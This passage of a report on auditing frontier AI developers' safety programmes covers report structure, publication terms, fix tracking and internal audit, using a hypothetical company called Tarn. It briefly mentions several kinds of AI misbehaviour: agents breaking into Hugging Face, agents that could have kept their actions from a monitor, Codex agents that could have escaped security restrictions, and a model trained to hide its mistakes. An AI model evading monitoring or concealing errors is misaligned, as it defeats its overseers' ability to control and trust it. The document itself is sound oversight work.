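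Serious risks can also fall between reports or outside all of them. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's framework treats misuse by people and misalignment of models separately, which leaves out a person misusing a model that is also scheming. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, Zvi finds it odd that the company excluded cyberattacks from its core threats. He understands the argument that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. His objection seems right, since AI agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

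Separate reviews of individual chapters, such as METR's and SecureBio's reviews for the August report, do not solve this problem. Zvi notes that Anthropic's trustees had not used their power to request an outside review of the report.

Reviewers can test the safety work as a whole with a single table. Each row is a conclusion about risk that the company relies on, and each column is a piece of evidence, such as a test, a survey or a monitoring system. The reviewers mark the evidence that each conclusion depends on. Evidence that supports many conclusions deserves a very careful check. The reviewers then compare the rows with their own list of threats to find risks about which the company has reached no conclusion.

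One weak report also does not show that the programme is weak, especially if the company asked for criticism and acted on it. The Baker Panel could draw conclusions about BP's safety management because it found similar faults at all five refineries.

### Checks on the experts' judgement

Competence reviews depend on the opinions of a few people, so the commissioning party should try to test those opinions. It could ask two teams to review the same report without seeing each other's notes. If they agree about which weaknesses are serious, they are probably responding to the work rather than their own preferences. The board should hear both views if the teams disagree.

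The overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed, using the same calculation biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 problems in a Tarn risk report and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of all problems. Its 10 problems would then be half of a total of about 20. The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about 4 that neither noticed.

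The calculation assumes that all problems are equally easy to find. Both teams will notice the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Reviewers are also scarce, so a board might reserve a second team for the one or two reports on which the most depends. Alternatively, the members of a single team could read the report separately at first, which requires fewer reviewers. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found that their combined first impressions contained many of the problems they later documented, and that the more experienced members spotted more of them.

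Reviewers can also compare the company's past forecasts with what happened. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. Suppose Tarn's staff made 20 forecasts last year, each giving a model a 10 per cent chance of reaching some dangerous score before the next test. About two of those events should have happened. If seven did, Tarn is underestimating its models, because the chance of seven or more would be only about 1 in 400 if the 10 per cent figure were right and the events were independent.

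This check works only if staff wrote down specific probabilities. An employee who put the chance at "less than 50 per cent" would be hard to prove wrong whatever happened. If a company has no forecasts that reviewers can score, the reviewers should report that, since the company's managers have no way of knowing whether to trust their own experts.

Past risk ratings can also serve as forecasts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) is a commentary on the cybersecurity site rud.is that shares its title with Anthropic's own report. According to the commentary, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, and revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. A reviewer could ask which other conclusions from those eleven months depended on the classifiers working.

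Reviewers can also take a failure like this one, whose outcome is known, and follow it through the organisation from the first sign of trouble to the last change the company made. At Tarn, they might discover that a tester noticed the 40 refused questions on March 2 and told her team leader two days later. The leader forgot to pass this on, and the safety committee approved the result on March 20. In May an engineer corrected the scoring script while moving it to a new server, but nobody told the committee or rechecked the earlier decisions. The tester and the engineer were both competent, but Tarn had no reliable way to get what they knew to the people who approved releases.

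Missed warnings look obvious in hindsight, so the lead can give some reviewers only the documents that existed on March 20 and ask what they would have decided. If they would have approved the result too, the committee's mistake was understandable, and Tarn needs a better process more than better people. The reviewers should also trace a warning that proved false. A company that has investigated only warnings that proved correct was lucky, because it couldn't have known in advance which ones would. Staff who raised a reasonable concern and were wrong also need to know that they can raise another.

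## Reporting the findings and following them up

After 12 weeks at Tarn, the reviewers know much more about its safety work than the board does, and they have to report what they know in a form directors can act on. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions.

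### What a usable report contains

A report on a whole safety programme needs further parts, because its readers must also judge the reviewers and the conditions they worked under.

| Part | What the reviewers write | Example from Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The questions, the period, and each exclusion with its reason | Nobody on the team could judge work on chemical weapons |
| Access | Every request and the company's answer | Tarn granted 57 of 60 requests, refused two and never answered one |
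| Methods | How they chose samples and ran tests | They drew 20 of the 40 internal deployments at random |
| Findings | Each problem, its evidence and its severity | 2 critical, 4 significant, 9 minor |
| Confidence | How sure they are of each finding, and why | High for the scoring error, low for what the model could do in a laboratory |
| Disagreements | Who disagreed about what, by role if not by name | Two reviewers thought one critical finding was only significant |
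| Conflicts of interest | Payment, shares, past jobs and personal ties | One researcher worked for a rival until 2025 and has sold her shares |
| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, and how that affects the conclusions | Without three missing passages, readers cannot check finding 6 |
| Company's response | Its objections, and the reviewers' answers | Tarn accepts 13 of the 15 findings |

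Reviewers should rate the severity of each finding separately from their confidence in it. A possible weakness in how Tarn guards its model weights may need attention before a proven case of late paperwork. If the report combined the two ratings, the board could not tell these two findings apart.

The record of access matters most when the company has refused something. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, as standards for financial auditors already provide. If a file is missing at Tarn, the reviewers should not give a favourable answer to any question that depended on it, but they should not treat its absence as proof of wrongdoing.

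Teams often settle a disagreement by choosing vaguer words. The board would learn more from two clear opinions and the reasons for each. The lead should still sign the report, since there is some evidence that financial audits improve when the person in charge has to sign them.

After the company replies to the draft, the reviewers should publish the company's objections alongside their own answers and keep their judgement of the company's original work on record, as METR did with its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

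Here is a weak way to report Tarn's biology test:

> Some aspects of Tarn's biological evaluation process would benefit from further refinement.

A stronger version of the same finding would be:

> This finding is critical. Tarn's safety committee approved a biology score of 71 per cent on March 20. The scoring script had counted 40 refusals as wrong answers. The model answered the other 160 questions and got 142 right, or 89 per cent. Tarn's framework requires extra safeguards at 80 per cent. A tester noticed the refusals on March 2, but the committee never heard about them. The reviewers reran the script and are highly confident about the error. They do not know how much the model could help someone make a weapon, because the questions came from textbooks. Tarn should add the safeguards now and retest an unrestricted version of the model by October 30.

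Tarn could accept the weak version and change nothing, because nobody could check later whether the "refinement" had happened. The strong version gives the board a cause, a consequence and a deadline. It is also fairer to Tarn, because the reviewers admit what they don't know and do not accuse the company of breaking its framework.

### Confidential and public versions

Staff tend to speak more freely if they expect only their own company to read the report, which is why INPO keeps its evaluations and grades confidential. Managers may also hand over more documents if they don't expect journalists or opposing lawyers to see the results. But a company can easily ignore a confidential report, because customers, insurers and governments can't respond to findings they haven't read. Other developers also can't learn from the faults it describes.

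Some findings are dangerous to publish straight away. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes two weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found last summer. OpenAI's agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The other could have let the company's Codex programming agents get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. Instructions for exploiting either weakness would have helped attackers until OpenAI fixed it. But other developers may have similar weaknesses, so they need to hear about these findings eventually.

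Brundage and colleagues propose different versions for different readers.

| Reader | Version | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The board, senior executives and sometimes a regulator | The full report | Order fixes, or stop a release |
| Other employees and relevant government bodies | A lightly redacted report | Look for the same fault in their own area |
| The public | A standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions | Decide how far to trust the company, and press it to change |

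Under the proposal, the company could publish the summary itself, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions until a standard-setting body could take over.

This is better than choosing between secrecy and full publication, because staff can speak with some confidentiality and outsiders still learn the result. The summary is the weak point, because a company could write one that was accurate in every sentence and still gave the worst finding half a line. The reviewers should write it themselves and list every critical and significant finding, even if they have to leave out the details. Tarn's summary might include "Finding 6, critical: a weakness in the protection of model weights. Details withheld until January 15." The date matters because temporary secrecy easily becomes permanent if nobody has to ask for an extension.

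### The negotiations over publication

In June 2026 OpenAI still had the right to approve what an evaluator published about its work. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Readers could take these conditions into account, but they could not know what METR would have written without them.

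Both companies promised evaluators more independence in September. Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". The public letter on embedded evaluators, which had more than 200 signatures by October, also called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

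Reuters reported in October, however, that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish in private talks as recently as October 5, citing two people familiar with them. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

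Trade secrets are a fair concern, but they can be hard to separate from safety information. Another person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risk. For example, if a secret training method had taught a model to hide its mistakes, reviewers could hardly explain the danger without revealing something about the method.

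By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one of Reuters' sources. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

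That exception could matter for Accenture's Faculty, which in September was still working out with Anthropic what it could see and how it would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, Anthropic could block reports from the evaluator with by far the most money behind it. A new firm would also have a reason to be lenient at first, because the company it is judging would decide when it could report freely. To deal with inexperience, Anthropic could check drafts for errors and secrets without having a right to approve the conclusions.

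OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose this in their summer pilot, though OpenAI may have meant its practice for newer agreements. An evaluator should still get that right in writing, because a company's description of its usual practice does not bind it. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

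Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, announced in November, is clearly better than METR's terms in June. As quoted by thezvi, it lets OpenAI ask to redact confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and it lets Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. OpenAI has also published protocols for resolving disputes and for how long assessors wait before disclosing a problem. Reviewers negotiating with another developer can cite these terms as a precedent.

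Contracts cannot remove all the pressure on reviewers. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after hearing from OpenAI. They told Reuters that they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that some of their judgement calls in drafting and redacting it were influenced by a worry that developers would be deterred from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made the same point to Reuters when she said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". As long as developers can stop inviting reviewers, even a reviewer with full control of the text has a reason to hold back. A law or board resolution guaranteeing the next review would help more than another contract clause about editing.

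### From a finding to a fix

A company can know about a problem for a long time without fixing it. In 2017 attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through known weaknesses that the company had not fixed, even though it had a risk register and written incident-handling policies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) uses the case to show that a company's oversight can look sound on paper while its technical controls fail.

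Each finding needs one named owner, a deadline and an agreed test of whether the fix has worked. The owner must have the power to make the change, so a junior tester should not own a finding about how the safety committee gets its information.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biology test counted refusals as wrong answers | Head of evaluation | October 30 | An outside biologist retests an unrestricted model and checks the scoring |
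| Earlier approvals relied on the same script | Chair of the safety committee | November 13 | The committee reconsiders every affected approval using corrected scores |
| Warnings stopped at team leaders | Chief executive | December 18 | Five harmless test warnings each reach the committee within two days |
| Only two people work on theft of model weights | Head of security | January 29 | New staff are in post, and an outside specialist has tested the defences |

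Tarn should add the extra safeguards to the released model as soon as its board reads about the biology test, because a deadline for the final fix does not protect anyone in the meantime. It should remove the safeguards only if the new results justify it.

Somebody other than the owner should then check the fix. CNA reports that METR and Redwood, for example, had not verified OpenAI's fixes after their summer pilot. The checker should first try to reproduce the original fault, then look for the same cause elsewhere. At Tarn, someone who checked only the corrected scoring script would have found nothing wrong and missed the old approvals that nobody had reconsidered.

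The reviewers should also return to check the fixes. Gomez and colleagues cite one major model release roughly every 110 days, so a team that waited a year would return about three releases later. Tarn's board could ask two of the ten reviewers to check the critical fixes after three months, and a larger group to check the rest after six. The reviewers should publish the results as counts, such as "11 of 15 findings closed, 3 late, 1 reopened".

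The contract should set out what happens if the company doesn't fix a finding, because the reviewers lose most of their influence once they leave the site. At Tarn, a critical finding could go to the chief executive when it was two weeks overdue and to the board when it was four weeks overdue. After eight weeks, the reviewers could tell the public that it was still open. The board should also hold back any release that depends on the missing fix. Without such terms, a company could put off a fix for years, as Japan did with its nuclear inspections.

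The board may have good reasons to leave a fault unrepaired. A repair might be expensive and remove little risk, or the company might be about to retire the system. The board should then record its reasons and the name of whoever accepted the risk, so that the next reviewers can judge the decision.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that lists each developer's policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and its recent audit conclusions. If the tracker also listed overdue findings, investors and customers could see which companies act on their reviews.

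### Internal audit between reviews

Outside reviewers cannot chase overdue fixes every week. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers give work like this to an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Listed companies and banks commonly have one.

An internal audit team can follow a fix for months, and it works inside the company's security system, so it can review material that would be risky to share with outsiders. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of audits for the board to approve. Professional standards require the company to reassess the risks behind that plan at least once a year, but Gomez and colleagues think AI developers should update the plan more often. For a sudden problem, the team could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. After a serious failure, it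 could repeat an audit every three or six months to confirm that the fix still works before the company makes further changes to its models.

Their paper includes a sample finding that a company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation, and that routine deletion has destroyed important data before anyone could investigate. The auditors rate the risk as medium because the company cannot find the cause of an incident and may therefore repeat it. They recommend keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. The finding has an owner, and management promises a change by the first quarter, subject to legal review.

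This is a good model, but it leaves the company two loopholes. The company could use "subject to legal review" to delay the change indefinitely. The sample also does not specify what evidence would close the finding, although Gomez and colleagues say elsewhere that auditors need such evidence. For example, an auditor could flag a harmless test session and check 80 days later that the full log still exists.

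Companies can employ their internal auditors directly, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems best, but outsiders may think the company is judging its own work, and an auditor who came from the safety team might check controls they had helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, and the company must share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues prefer to have an employee lead the audit team, with the option of bringing in outside specialists. This arrangement could also help signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, who must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its most serious risks properly.

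Their proposal draws on long practice in other industries but not on a trial at a frontier developer. Internal auditors also depend on the company for their pay and may own its shares, so they should not make the final decision on critical findings. At Tarn, the internal auditors could close the nine minor findings and prepare the evidence that the outside reviewers would need to close the other six. On their return visit, the reviewers could recheck a few of the nine to see how reliable the internal auditors are. Only the board should be able to dismiss the chief audit executive.

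### How to read a clean report

A report with no serious findings should make readers less worried about a company, but how much less depends on how good the reviewers are at finding problems. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

Suppose 30 of 100 safety programmes have a serious deficiency, and reviewers find it in 60 per cent of those programmes but also raise a false alarm at 10 per cent of the sound ones. They then give clean reports to 12 deficient programmes and 63 sound ones, so 12 of the 75 clean reports (16 per cent) belong to deficient programmes. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious deficiency from 30 to 16 per cent.

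In general, if p is the chance of a deficiency before the review, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean report is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The next table keeps p at 30 per cent and f at 10 per cent, and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance of a deficiency after a clean report | After a report of a serious deficiency |
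|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 28% | 46% |
| 40% | 22% | 63% |
| 60% | 16% | 72% |
| 80% | 9% | 77% |
| 95% | 2% | 80% |

At a detection rate of 10 per cent, the reviewers flag sound programmes as often as deficient ones, so their report is worthless. At 20 per cent, which is a plausible rate, a clean report is hardly more informative. In the US Labor Department's first study of benefit-plan audits, peer review seems to have flagged the firms behind only about 17 per cent of the deficient audits. The comparison is loose, because peer reviewers grade whole firms and the department examined single audits.

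Nobody knows the detection rate for reviews of AI developers, but readers can make a rough guess from the review report's sections on access and methods. A row near the top of the table is appropriate if the company chose the files and interviewees. Readers can use a lower row if the reviewers drew their own samples, reran tests on unrestricted models and caught most of the problems planted to test them.

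Control over publication also changes the result. Suppose the reviewers still find 60 per cent of deficiencies, but companies get half of all critical reports softened until they read as clean. On average, 87.5 reports would then appear clean, and 21 of those would cover deficient programmes. The chance of a deficiency after a clean report would rise from 16 to 24 per cent, even though the reviewers had done the same work.
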